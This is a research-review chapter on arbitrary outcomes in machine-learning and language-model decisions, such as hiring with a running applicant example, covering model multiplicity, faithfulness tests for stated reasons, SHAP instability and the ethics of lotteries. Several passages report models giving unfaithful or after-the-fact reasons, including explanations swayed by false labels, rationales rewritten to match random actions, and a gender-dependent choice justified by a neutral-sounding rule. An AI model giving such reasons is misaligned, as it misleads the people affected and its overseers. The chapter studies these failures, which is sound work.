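How often models disagree varies widely between tasks. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 models to classify medical images, in groups of 50. The models within each group differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. The share of patients on whom the models in a group did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one group of blood cell models to 50% for one group of breast ultrasound models.

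Part of the disagreement in the ultrasound task may come from weaker models, because some models' accuracy differed by as much as 16 percentage points, though the tests were too small to show that any of them was truly worse. When a larger network raised average accuracy on the ultrasounds from 84.7% to 89.1%, the share of patients with a unanimous result rose by 12.8 percentage points. On chest X-rays, the larger network was no more accurate and that share barely changed, although the models disagreed about different patients than before.

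In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), Singh and Castillo found fairly mild disagreement in a setting close to the one Marx and colleagues studied. They used records from RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending, and built 78 possible replacements of similar accuracy. On average, two of these models agreed on 91% of people. By their worst-case formula, that average could be as low as 55% for 78 models that are each wrong a third of the time. The real models agreed more because they tended to be wrong about the same people, even though they weighted the risk factors very differently.

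The 9% disagreement between random pairs of models differs from the earlier figures partly because it is a different measure. All 78 models agreed on about 70% of people, so about 30% could have received a different prediction from at least one of them. That share is much closer to the 44% ambiguity on COMPAS. It would also tend to grow with more models, just as the number of cases that ever change grows with the number of runs.

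The measure isn't the whole explanation, because self-consistency also compares pairs of models, and Cooper and colleagues found far lower self-consistency on COMPAS. Singh and Castillo suggest that it helped to require that a worse value on any risk factor never lower a person's score, and to keep only models with small gaps between groups' error rates. They studied a single prison system and note that they can't tell from their sample of models whether some other acceptable model would change a given person's prediction.

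The disagreements were concentrated near the cutoff, where Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the 78 models produces. In the Catalan test, this cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled as likely to reoffend from 43% under their basic models to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders whom the system missed from 17% to 31%. Marx and colleagues had also suggested that developers consider giving people with conflicting predictions the favourable one.

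Worst-case and average measures are useful for different decisions. If Reyes appeals, it matters whether any defensible model, however unusual, would have accepted the application. An employer that plans to replace its model needs to know how many outcomes that particular swap would change. Neither measure shows how many final decisions would change if a person makes them. To study this, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) randomly varied which of two equally accurate models' scores college admissions reviewers saw.

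### Estimating disagreement without retraining many models

Training 101 models is easy when each takes seconds, but it is rarely practical with a large neural network. One alternative is dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's internal units while it makes a prediction. Each selection acts as a slightly different model, and the auditor keeps those that are still accurate enough. According to *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026), this takes much less computation than repeated retraining. Ganesh and colleagues also describe a method that measures how quickly a trained model's error grows as its internal numbers change. If changing them in some direction hardly increases the error, there are other good models in that direction. Both methods search only near one trained model, so they can miss good models that work quite differently.

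*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) presents a method for models that an operator has fine-tuned, or trained further on examples of its own task. The method needs several fine-tuned models but not the full set. For each case, it averages the models' probabilities, takes the distance of that average from 0.5, and subtracts the average amount by which the predictions move after a tiny change to the numbers that represent the input. If the average probability is 0.80 and the predictions move by 0.05 on average, the score is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. A case with a low score goes to a human expert.

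One study compared small ensembles with a reference group of 100 models. In a test on recognising paraphrases, a check based on one model failed to flag about 40% of the wrong predictions. With three models it missed about 25%, and with all 100 about 15%. Adding more than about ten models made little difference. The study also fine-tuned a language model on records about income and bank customers, a task closer to decisions about applicants than recognising paraphrases is.

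*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes measuring how much models conflict about each individual and making the results available to the organisations that use a system, so that they can judge whether its output about a particular person is reliable enough to act on.

An employer using a hosted language model usually can't switch off the model's internal units or alter its internal numbers, but it can compare the few models it would seriously consider using. Running 1,000 applicants' files 20 times through each of three models takes 60,000 runs, and the employer can begin with a smaller random sample. It should report each model's accuracy on cases with known outcomes, the share of applicants whose usual outcome changes when one model replaces another, and how much of the variance in decisions is within models and how much is between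 them.

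## Testing the reasons the model gives

Suppose the employer's letter tells Dana Reyes that someone with fifteen years in management is too senior for the job. An auditor can ask whether another run that rejected Reyes would have given the same reason, and whether Reyes's seniority affected the decision at all. The first question is about steadiness and the second about faithfulness. Stated reasons are faithful if they name what in fact moved the decision, however convincing they sound. One property does not guarantee the other, so there are four combinations:

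| | The cited fact moved the decision | The cited fact did not move it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same reason every time | Every rejection cites seniority, and a less senior applicant would do better | Every rejection cites seniority, but a career gap is what lowers *p* |
| Different reasons | Some rejections cite seniority and others the gap, and each remark tipped its own run | Rejections cite seniority, the gap or a missing degree, but the résumé's layout decides |

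Steady false reasons are easy to miss, because fifty identical letters look like strong evidence.

The model may give different reasons in different runs, and each can still be a true account of its own run. Before the model writes its first judgement of Reyes, the chance of an interview is 58%. If it writes "overqualified", the chance falls to 25%, so a rejection letter that cites seniority gives a reason that helped cause the rejection in that run. Another run may focus on a career gap and also end in rejection. An auditor who can see and edit the model's reasoning can test whether a remark affected the decision by having the model continue many times from just before the remark and many times from just after it, then comparing how often each set ends in an interview.

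A stated reason can be faithful to *p*, the share of runs in which the file succeeds, if the cited fact changes that share. It can also be faithful to a single run, if the model's remark changed that run's likely outcome.

### Comparing reasons across runs

To measure how steady the model's reasons are, the auditor runs one file many times and compares the reasons from runs with the same outcome, since an acceptance and a rejection ought to have different reasons. The model accepts Reyes with probability *p* = 0.58, so it takes about 240 runs to collect 100 rejections.

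The auditor then sorts the reasons into categories, which researchers call coding. Two people read a sample of rejections, agree on a short list of categories, and code a second sample separately to see where their definitions are unclear. The list should have separate categories for opposite reasons, because Reyes would respond differently to "too much experience" than to "too little experience."

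Suppose Reyes's rejections give experience as the main reason 60% of the time, career gaps 25% and a missing degree 15%. Two letters match if both cite experience, both cite gaps or both cite the degree:

0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15² = 0.36 + 0.0625 + 0.0225 = 0.445.

So two rejection letters would give the same main reason only 44.5% of the time, although one reason accounts for most of the rejections.

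Even that much agreement may have little to do with Reyes, because some reasons fit almost anyone. Krippendorff's alpha can test for this. If two rejections of the same applicant differ in their main reason 55.5% of the time, and two rejections drawn at random from all applicants differ 60% of the time, alpha is 1 − 0.555/0.60, or about 0.08. Rejections of different applicants would then share a main reason nearly as often as repeated rejections of the same applicant.

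A language model can code thousands of letters, but its coding also needs checking. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), models rated the passages offered as grounds for court outcomes and often disagreed about the same document, while a legal expert's ratings were stable. (The test had only 30 documents.)

*The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) automated the comparison of reasons across runs, using human resources texts. Four models checked 320 performance reviews and career statements against written rules, 90 times each at temperature 0. Software extracted the number, quotation or key words from each reason and grouped nearly identical ones. The steadiness score is the share of runs in the largest group.

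Repeated runs of the same model gave the same verdict more than 99% of the time, but the steadiness of the reasons ranged from 19% to 99%. Steadiness was highest for a rule that required a specific phrase and lowest for a 200-word limit. A model might pass the same text in one run for having 185 words and in another for having 192, and at least one of those counts is wrong. Steadiness was 35% for judging whether a career statement sounded action-oriented, partly because the models picked different words as evidence, though those reasons could all be valid.

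Some of the scores are low because the grouping is strict and can put two phrasings of one idea in different groups. The number of runs also affects the score. The word-count score was 33% in sets of five runs and 19% over all 90, because the largest group in a set of five always holds at least 20% of the runs.

### Similar text, different reasons

A quicker method skips the coding and uses a second model to turn each letter into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. The auditor then calculates the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. But two letters about the same application share most of their vocabulary, so they can score high even if they give different reasons.

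Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, compared text similarity with the overlap in cited factors. They asked six models 150 medical exam questions, ten times each at a temperature of 0.7, and requested three to five key factors with every answer. Average text similarity ranged from 0.66 to 0.89 across the models, while the overlap in factors ranged from 0.03 to 0.14.

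The overlap scores use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of factors two lists share by the number of distinct factors across both lists. Two lists of five with one factor in common score 1/9, or 0.11. Part of the gap may come from wording, if the comparison treated "heart defect" and "cardiac anomaly" as different factors. Even so, an auditor who reported only the text similarity would have called these reasons fairly consistent.

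### Explanations computed by another program

Some systems attach a calculated explanation to a decision. A common method, SHAP, uses the Shapley value from game theory to assign each input fact a share of the prediction.

Take a lender whose model puts an applicant's risk of default at 50%. The applicant wants a large loan and has low savings. SHAP replaces one or both of these facts with values from other people's records and sees what the model predicts:

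| Facts kept | Predicted risk |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 20% |
| Large loan only | 30% |
| Low savings only | 36% |
| Both | 50% |

Adding the loan raises the risk by 10 points if it is added first and by 14 if it is added second, so its share is the average, 12. The share for low savings is the average of 16 and 20, or 18. The two shares add up to the full rise of 30 points, and low savings is the main reason for it.

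The replacement values usually come from a random sample of records. Another sample might give 38% for the loan alone and 32% for the savings alone. The loan's share would then be 18 and the savings' share 12, so the loan would replace the savings as the main reason, even though the model, the applicant and the prediction are the same.

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that SHAP, a method for estimating how much each factor contributed to a model's decision, often gives different reasons for the same decision when it is run again. In one case, a credit model confidently rejected an applicant, and two runs of SHAP had none of their top three factors in common. The first run listed the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration, and the second listed savings, the checking account and credit history. For one neural network on 45,000 credit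 records, the top factor differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. On two smaller datasets, the usual top factor ranked first about 96% of the time.

How much the reasons appear to vary also depends on the measure. If two factors with weights of 0.15 and 0.14 swap places, the weights have barely changed, but the applicant receives a different main reason. On the same credit records, almost no pairs of explanations exceeded Hwang and colleagues' threshold for distance between the weights, but 10% to 65% of pairs exceeded their threshold for changes in the top three factors, depending on the model and the sampling method.

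They also tried a variant that replaces the random sample with a compact summary of typical records. Its explanations varied much less between runs. But for a decision tree on the credit data, 89% of them exceeded the threshold when compared with a calculation on the full records, against 6% for random samples. The summary changes what SHAP computes, so the difference isn't just an error. Still, an operator that uses the summary to get more consistent explanations can end up further from the explanation it wanted.

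Changing the model can also change the reasons, even when the outcome stays the same. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained groups of 100 neural networks that differed only through chance in training, and found that networks could reach the same prediction from different features. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, found a mild version of this effect in simulated credit scores that followed a known formula. One accurate model gave credit utilisation slightly more weight than missed payments, and another ranked them the other way round.

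### Changing a fact that the model cites

Researchers test whether a letter gives the real reasons for a decision by changing the file and checking whether the outcome changes. Reading the letter closely will not show this. In the appeals-court test, a legal expert found nothing unsound in one model's analyses, even though they favoured opposite parties.

For Reyes, replacing ten of the fifteen years in management with a more junior job is a better test than deleting them, because a ten-year gap in the résumé is another reason to reject. The job titles also need to change, because "Director of IT" still signals seniority after the dates have changed. Some information can remain after any deletion. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that models may still classify a text as positive or negative after every word that expresses a feeling has been removed. An unchanged outcome is therefore only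 weak evidence against a reason.

As in a test for bias, the auditor also needs control edits. *ICE* (2026) compares deleting the words that an explanation picks out with deleting random words, using explanations calculated from the models' internals. The explanations beat random words 97% of the time for one model and task, but only about 15% of the time for GPT-2, an old model, working in French.

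*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a useful test is one the explanation could fail. The auditor should therefore decide beforehand which result would count against the explanation in the letter. A letter can also be partly faithful, as when it cites three facts and only one of them changes the outcome.

*From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) reports deletion tests on classroom transcripts, which models scored from 1 to 7 for the quality of the teacher's feedback. The researchers removed ten sentences one by one, starting with the one ranked most important. Removing the sentences SHAP picked for small specialised models typically changed those models' scores more than removing the sentences language models picked changed the language models' scores. This is not a direct comparison, because the two methods were used on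 different kinds of model, but removing the language models' picks also had little consistent effect on the specialised models' scores.

Tests should also keep the request for reasons as the employer wrote it. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that asking for an explanation changed how some models chose between risky options but had little effect on others, including GPT-5.1.

### Why one changed answer proves little

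Many published tests collect one answer for the original text and one for the edited text, then compare them. As in audits that change only the name, chance alone can make the two answers differ, and for Reyes it does 49% of the time. If the model cited five irrelevant facts about Reyes, such a test would wrongly confirm two or three of them.

A real effect can even produce fewer changed answers. Say that replacing fifteen years in management with five raises *p* to 0.78. The two answers then differ with probability

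0.58 × 0.22 + 0.42 × 0.78 = 0.455,

which is less than the 49% for an irrelevant fact. Starting only from rejections doesn't solve the problem. The edited file then gets an interview 78% of the time, but so does the unedited one 58% of the time, and a single yes hardly distinguishes them.

In a near-certain case, the same test misses real effects. An edit that raises *p* from 0.02 to 0.15 makes an interview seven times as likely, yet the two answers will agree 84% of the time.

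The auditor therefore has to estimate *p* before and after the edit. With 100 runs of each version, the 20-point shift is about three standard errors. Detecting a 10-point shift equally well takes more than 400 runs of each version.

Other versions of the test have the same weakness, and chance can make an explanation wrongly fail or pass. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a method that inserts random adjectives into the text. If the outcome changes and the new explanation doesn't mention the inserted word, the test counts the explanation as unfaithful. But if the outcome changed by chance, a faithful explanation wouldn't mention the word, so it would fail. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) includes a test that edits the explanation to support a different answer, gives it back to the model, and counts the original as faithful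 if the answer switches. If the answer switches by chance, an unfaithful explanation can pass. Both tests need repeated runs, with unedited reruns for comparison.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) measure the effect of each prompt edit over 30 responses rather than relying on a single changed answer. They built a program that spots odd behaviour in a model, proposes causes and edits the prompt to test them. In one case, 26 of 30 responses misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code could produce. When the program changed the misleading names of two of the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

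An investigation of this kind costs about $1 to $2. Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as effective if it moves the rate by at least 50 percentage points and as ineffective if it moves it by 15 or less. Thirty responses per prompt are plenty to detect a 50-point change. Near a rate of 50%, though, the standard error of the difference is 13 points, so some edits with a modest effect will look ineffective. An auditor who cares about a 10-point shift in Reyes's *p* needs many more runs.

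### Accuracy, consistency and agreement

Bolla and colleagues checked whether models are more likely to give faithful reasons, meaning reasons that affect their answers, when they are accurate, give the same answer every time or agree with other models. Operators may be tempted to skip testing the reasons of a system that does all three. For each medical question, the researchers took five concepts that the model had cited, removed them one at a time, and asked again. They counted a concept as a real cause if removing it changed the answer, and only 23.3% of the concepts did.

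All three signs were misleading. When the model's answer was correct, 21% of the concepts it cited passed, compared with 40% when it was wrong. The more consistently a model answered a question, the fewer of its concepts passed (correlation −0.47). Pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers, but the overlap in the concepts they cited was only 0.09. Two of them, MiniMax and MedGemma, agreed on 94% of answers with about the same overlap.

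The first two results are less secure than they look, because the test compares single answers. Across the six models, the most common answer came up in about 88% of repeated runs, so two runs of an unchanged question would differ at least 12% of the time. If the edited questions ran at the same temperature, chance alone would have passed about half as many concepts as the test did. Chance would also produce both patterns, since models' answers tend to vary most on questions they get wrong, and answers that vary more between runs also change more often after an edit, whatever the auditor removes.

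Another explanation may be that the questions were easy. If a patient has three symptoms that each point to the right diagnosis, removing any one doesn't change the answer, even though all three may have contributed. The same could happen with a résumé that has several serious weaknesses. Removing several facts at once would help reveal this. It is also unclear what some of the removals changed. In the published example, one concept that passed was the model's own diagnosis, which the summary of the case doesn't mention.

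These problems don't affect the result on agreement between models, which doesn't depend on the removal test. The 23.3% figure could be too high because of chance or too low because of overlapping clues. Either way, a correct and consistent answer is not evidence that the reasons the model gives for it are the real ones.

### Reasons written to fit

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether the reasons models give change to fit an irrelevant label. Five small open models compared two summaries of the same document at temperature 0. In most of the tests, the summaries were paraphrases with the same content, so neither was clearly better. The researchers labelled one as written by a language model and the other by an older program. Some of the labels were false.

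After seeing false labels and then the true ones, the judges changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time. In cases where the verdict stayed the same, two of the five models still wrote explanations that leaned towards the false label roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the time. In another test, the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, and 30% to 55% of explanations reflected the padding, for instance by treating length as a sign of detail.

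Requiring the judges to record their evidence before scoring helped. They wrote notes with quotations on each criterion, could not edit the notes afterwards, and had to score the summaries from the notes alone. The share of verdicts that changed after the labels were corrected fell to between 5% and 22%, partly because the judges declared more ties, which was the right answer for summaries with equal content. Telling the judges to work through a list of criteria did not work as well, and it made them more susceptible to padding. The study covers only summaries and gives no margins of error. An employer could try the same method by having the model quote the lines of a résumé that bear on each requirement before it decides, but would still have to test whether those lines affect the decision.

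Some systems are designed to draw yes or no at random, according to the model's probabilities, and to take the reasons from text the model generated separately. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026) simulated groups of AI agents this way. When other agents could see the rationales, the drawn action contradicted the written rationale in 27.2% of the honest agents' decisions. Such conflicts are especially likely when the probability of yes is near 0.5. The software discarded the conflicting rationales and sometimes had the model write a new one to match the action. A hiring system built this way could decide Reyes's application by a random draw and then send Reyes a fluent justification of the result.

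People also defend choices they did not make. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) cites experiments in which people gave convincing reasons for choices that the researchers had secretly switched. The paper is about language models that explain human decisions, but the standard it proposes is useful here too. An explanation has to do better than a plausible story made up by someone who knows the outcome.

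### What current models' explanations reveal

From 2023 onwards, researchers often tested a model's written reasoning by adding a hint to the question, such as a suggested answer, and checking whether the model said it had used the hint. These tests showed that the reasons a model gives can leave out something that decided its answer. They are less informative about current models, which follow such hints less often.

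Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead asked whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do with a similar case. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Some concerned people's income or whether an employee would leave. The observers, five other language models, saw one case with the tested model's answer and predicted its answer to the other case, with and without its explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

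gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If observers are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations helped the observers but left most of their errors uncorrected.

The explanations also did better than ones written by other models that had given the same answer, a comparison close to the one with a narrator that Wang asks for. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have some private knowledge of how they decide. Karvonen and colleagues found no such sign when they trained two small models to predict the effects of edits. After training on the same data, each model predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as its own. The two tests differ too much to establish whether models have this knowledge, and an auditor has to check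 a model's account of itself either way.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five observers made the wrong prediction. In one scenario with an unavoidable car accident, GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight and kill four men rather than swerve into four women. Its stated reason was that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved. Such cases did not generally involve protected traits. In the income task, explanations misled more often when the two cases differed in education or occupation, but no more often than usual when they differed in sex, race or age.

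Each model answered each case only once, so some of the failures may be due to chance. If a model answers yes to a case 58% of the time, even an observer with a perfect explanation can't predict a single answer correctly more than 58% of the time.

### Can a reason explain a random outcome?

That limit leads to an argument against giving reasons for close cases at all. Reyes wants to know why the answer was no rather than yes. The runs that ended in yes used the same résumé, model and instructions, so no fact about Reyes, including the fifteen years in management, explains the difference. The runs differed in a random choice between words, which is no reason to reject anybody. An operator that saved the random seed could perhaps replay the rejection exactly, but the seed has nothing to do with Reyes either.

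One reply is that reasons can explain *p*. Ice on a road helps explain a crash, even though most drivers got through safely, because it made a crash more likely. Similarly, Reyes's seniority lowered the chance of an interview from 78% to 58%. This is a fact about how the system treats Reyes, and an auditor can test it.

The reasons a model gives can also explain how a particular run reached its decision. For example, once the model had written "overqualified", a rejection became likely, and the rest of its answer followed from that remark. Critics can answer that the random variation just happened earlier, since nothing in the applicant's file explains why the model wrote "overqualified" in this run and "experienced" in the previous one.

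Both sides are right, but about different questions. Reyes can learn from the reasons what counted against the application and how the model reached its answer in that run, but not why that run ended in rejection when most would end in an interview. How much this matters depends on *p*. An applicant with a *p* of 0.02 would be rejected in nearly every run, so the file almost fully explains the rejection. Reyes's *p* is 0.58, so a letter that lists only the file's weaknesses would hide the fact that its strengths are usually enough to get an interview.

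Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating a model's explanations as arguments for people to evaluate rather than as accounts of how it reached a decision. A recruiter doesn't need to know what caused the model's decision to judge whether fifteen years in management is a good reason to turn someone down for a mid-level job. But an employer who writes "we rejected you because" in a letter is making a claim about the cause, and should be able to support it.

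### A truthful explanation of a close case

Suppose the employer runs Reyes's file another 100 times and then tests the three reasons that the rejections cite. A truthful letter could read:

> We did not select you for an interview. A language model assessed your application, and we used the result of a single run. We have since run your application 100 more times without changing anything. The system recommended an interview in 58 runs and a rejection in 42, so the result you received depended largely on chance. In your run, the model wrote that fifteen years in management made you too senior for this job. This was also the main reason in 25 of the 42 later rejections, while eleven cited a gap in your career and six cited the lack of a degree. We tested each reason by changing that fact in your application and running the new version 100 times. The system recommended an interview in 78 runs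 with five years in management, 61 with the gap filled, and 63 with a degree added. Your seniority lowered your chance of an interview, but the other two differences are too small to tell apart from chance.

Writing this letter requires 400 runs, all on the version of the system that rejected Reyes. If the supplier has replaced that version, the letter has to include a warning that the new runs may not show how the old version behaved. If the system rejects an applicant in 99 runs out of 100, the letter doesn't need a paragraph about chance, but the employer should still test the reason.

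An employer that has kept only the original run can't honestly write most of this. It can report what the model wrote about Reyes's seniority, and add that nobody has tested whether seniority affected the decision or how often the system would have decided differently.

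## Judging whether the variation is unfair

Dana Reyes could make two complaints about the rejection. The system was inconsistent, because the same application also earned an interview. And if a random choice between words decided the result, the employer had no good reason for the rejection. The chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* in the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* treats inconsistency and lack of reasons as two kinds of arbitrariness.

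Consistency and good reasons can each occur without the other. In the chapter's example, a coach who always picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers is consistent but has no good reason, because the colour doesn't help the team win. Two careful recruiters can both have good reasons and still give Reyes opposite answers. Fixing the random seed would make Reyes's rejection repeatable without providing a better reason for it.

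According to the chapter, inconsistency is unjust because it treats similar people differently and makes it hard for them to plan. Reyes, for example, can't tell whether to retrain or apply again. Deciding without good reasons also disrespects the people affected. Companies are often legally free to decide badly, but few people would tolerate a lender that flipped a coin. The chapter concludes that when the stakes are high, even private companies have some duty to justify how they decide.

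### Equal chances, different results

One well-known definition of fairness leaves room for chance. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, require a system to give similar people similar probabilities of each outcome, a condition known as individual fairness. Someone first has to decide how different any two people, *x* and *y*, are for the task at hand, and express this as a number *d*(*x*, *y*) between 0 and 1. If *M*(*x*) stands for the outcome probabilities that the system gives to *x*, the condition is

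*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*),

where *D* measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. One choice for *D* is half the sum of the differences. If *x* has an acceptance probability of *p* and *y* has one of *q*, this gives

½(|*p* − *q*| + |(1 − *p*) − (1 − *q*)|) = |*p* − *q*|.

So two people's acceptance probabilities may differ by no more than the people do.

Suppose another applicant, Lee Novak, matches Reyes in every way that matters for the job. The difference between them is 0, so the condition requires the same *p* for both. If *p* is 0.58, the system meets the condition by giving them equal chances, but 49% of the time it will still interview one and reject the other.

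Other kinds of variation do break the rule. If a stray line break lowers Novak's *p* to 0.40, two equivalent applicants have different chances. The same is true if the supplier changes the model after Reyes applies but before Novak does.

A strict cutoff also breaks the rule that two applicants' chances of acceptance may differ by no more than the applicants themselves do. Suppose a regulator defines the difference between two applicants as the gap between their scores divided by 20, up to a maximum of 1. Applicants with scores of 69 and 71 then differ by 0.1, but a cutoff of 70 gives them acceptance probabilities of 0 and 1, which is ten times the permitted difference. A system could comply by raising the acceptance probability steadily from 0 at a score of 60 to 1 at a score of 80, which would give these two applicants probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55. Dwork and colleagues use randomised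 decisions to keep a system from treating nearly equal applicants in opposite ways.

Equal probabilities are not enough to make decisions fair. An employer who ignored every file and decided by coin toss would satisfy the condition, because everyone would have a *p* of 0.5. Dwork and colleagues point out that giving everyone the same odds always satisfies it, so they combine it with the goal of minimising the decision-maker's losses. Their rule limits how differently a system may treat people, but it doesn't require good reasons for how the system treats them.

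The condition also depends entirely on how someone measures the difference between people. Dwork and colleagues call this one of the most challenging parts of their approach, and want the measure to be public and open to revision. An employer that has never written down what makes two IT managers alike can't show that it meets the condition.

### When a lottery is fair

The philosopher John Broome has given an influential account of why drawing lots can be fair. As Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly*, the account starts from claims. A claim is a reason to give someone a good because the decision-maker owes it to that person. Fairness requires treating equal claims equally. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to neither would be perfectly fair but a terrible waste. Drawing lots is the second-fairest option, because the patients end up with unequal results but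 had equal chances.

Broome also favours lotteries when claims are unequal, with better odds for people with stronger claims. Jain, Creel and Wilson apply this to decisions made with predictive models in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024). They argue that a stronger claim should bring a better chance, but that people with weaker claims should still have some chance. If two patients need the same kidney, and one has a 51% chance of surviving with it and the other 49%, always choosing the first gives the second no chance because of a difference of two percentage points.

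They also argue that a model's ranking is uncertain because it depends on which facts someone recorded and which past cases the model learned from. It will therefore underrate some people, and if decisions always follow the ranking, the same people will lose out every time.

The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery can be very unfair. If one patient has a 99% chance of survival and the other has 1%, the second might still win. Jain and colleagues respond by limiting the lottery to close cases. They tested this on Swiss records of unemployed people, with enough places to support a quarter of them. The ordinary ranking gave the places to those judged most likely to stay out of work for at least a year, and about 63% of those selected did. The alternative gave half the places to the top 12.5% outright and filled the rest by a weighted lottery among the next 25%. This lowered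 the share who stayed unemployed that long by only 0.8%.

Sampling from a language model looks a little like this partial lottery, since chance matters most in close cases. But it lacks several features that make a lottery fair.

Nobody tells the applicants that chance affects the decision. Saunders (2008), in *The Equality of Lotteries*, argues that a lottery can be fair even with a biased coin, provided that nobody knows which way the bias goes, so secret odds are not always a problem. Reyes, however, doesn't know that chance was involved at all. Someone who receives a letter like Reyes's may conclude that they are unsuited to the work, which losing a known lottery would give them no reason to think.

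In a weighted lottery, the organiser sets the odds according to people's claims. Nobody chose Reyes's 0.58, which results from the model's training, the wording of the instructions and a temperature setting that the employer may never have looked at. Raising the temperature could bring a strong and a weak applicant's chances closer together even if their claims stayed the same.

The odds may also reflect errors by the model. Suppose two applicants each have a *p* of 0.5. One is a borderline candidate about whom sensible recruiters would disagree. The other is clearly qualified, but in half the runs the model overlooks a certificate on the second page. A lottery might be fair to the first applicant, but the second needs a decision that takes the certificate into account.

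Finally, a lottery normally gives each person one ticket, but an applicant can get a second chance from a model by submitting the same résumé under a different email address. For an applicant with a 58% chance of acceptance on each submission, submitting twice raises the chance of at least one acceptance to 82%.

A lottery with poorly chosen odds can be less fair than no lottery. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) give an example in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. If two candidates' fair chances would be 0.9 and 0.1, choosing the stronger one outright gives chances of 1 and 0, which are closer to the ideal than the 0.5 and 0.5 of a coin toss. They also doubt that fairness requires weighted lotteries, because Broome gives little argument for them. Perhaps the good should go to the person with the strongest claim.

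Saunders compares deliberate lotteries with "natural" ones, such as giving school places to the children who live closest, and prefers deliberate lotteries when the natural one may be biased. This applies to language models too, since the odds they give an applicant can shift with the applicant's name or writing style. An employer who wants chance to decide between equally good candidates would do better to identify those candidates first and then draw lots openly.

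### One arbitrary rejection and many

Even if sampling is a bad lottery, the employer may not have wronged Reyes. Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that an isolated arbitrary decision by a private employer or lender usually wrongs nobody. They consider what a complaint about such a decision could mean and reject each version.

To the complaint that the decision was unpredictable, they answer that applicants have an interest in predictable employers but no general right to them. To the complaint that no rule constrained the decision, they answer that software follows rules, and that a procedure with a random step can still be a rule. The most plausible complaint is that the decision was unreasonable, which depends on whose interests a reasonable decision has to serve. If the employer owes a duty to society or to the applicant, it does wrong by failing in that duty,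 whether or not the decision was arbitrary. Without such a duty, the complaint can only be that the employer used a tool poorly suited to its own goals, and employers don't owe it to applicants to pursue those goals efficiently.

Creel and Hellman respond similarly to the demand to treat like cases alike. They argue that people are alike only for a particular purpose. A short woman and a tall man who make widgets equally well are alike for a factory but not for a men's basketball team. If the factory's software picks only one of them, it works badly and the factory loses out, but the person it passed over hasn't been wronged.

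They allow exceptions. Racial discrimination wrongs applicants even when it helps the employer. An employer can also wrong applicants by breaking a promise, and perhaps by abandoning criteria that people relied on. If the advertisement said the company would judge every application against a published list of skills, Reyes may have a complaint about a draw unrelated to the list.

The argument fits Reyes's case imperfectly. It assumes that an algorithm always gives the same result for the same input, but a language model that samples can give different results. The two cases are also clearly alike, because both are Reyes. Creel and Hellman could reply that the employer applied the same rule both times, which was "run the model once and accept the result". They point out that an employer may have a reason to randomise, such as a belief that lotteries are fair, but an employer who never noticed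 the randomness had no such reason. Whether the lack of a reason wrongs Reyes depends on whether employers owe applicants a duty to decide for good reasons. Creel and Hellman think there is no general duty of this kind, but according to the textbook chapter, high stakes create one.

Creel and Hellman judge an arbitrary rule differently when many employers use it. Suppose a model learns to reject graduates of Williams College because the few in its training records happened to be bad employees. A graduate loses one opportunity if one employer uses the model, but may be unable to find work if most employers do, which limits their freedom and their chance to develop their abilities. Harm on this scale needs a justification. An arbitrary rule provides none, and even a rule that serves employers well may not provide enough.

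Random variation can protect people from this kind of exclusion. If ten employers use the same model with the same instructions and each runs Reyes's file separately, the chance that all ten reject Reyes is 0.42¹⁰, or about 1 in 5,900. But the protection disappears if a supplier runs the file once and sends the stored result to all ten employers. Reyes then has a 42% chance of being rejected by all ten. Sampling also does little for people far from the borderline. Even with separate runs, an applicant with a *p* of 0.02 would be rejected by all ten employers 82% of the time.

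### Shared hiring software

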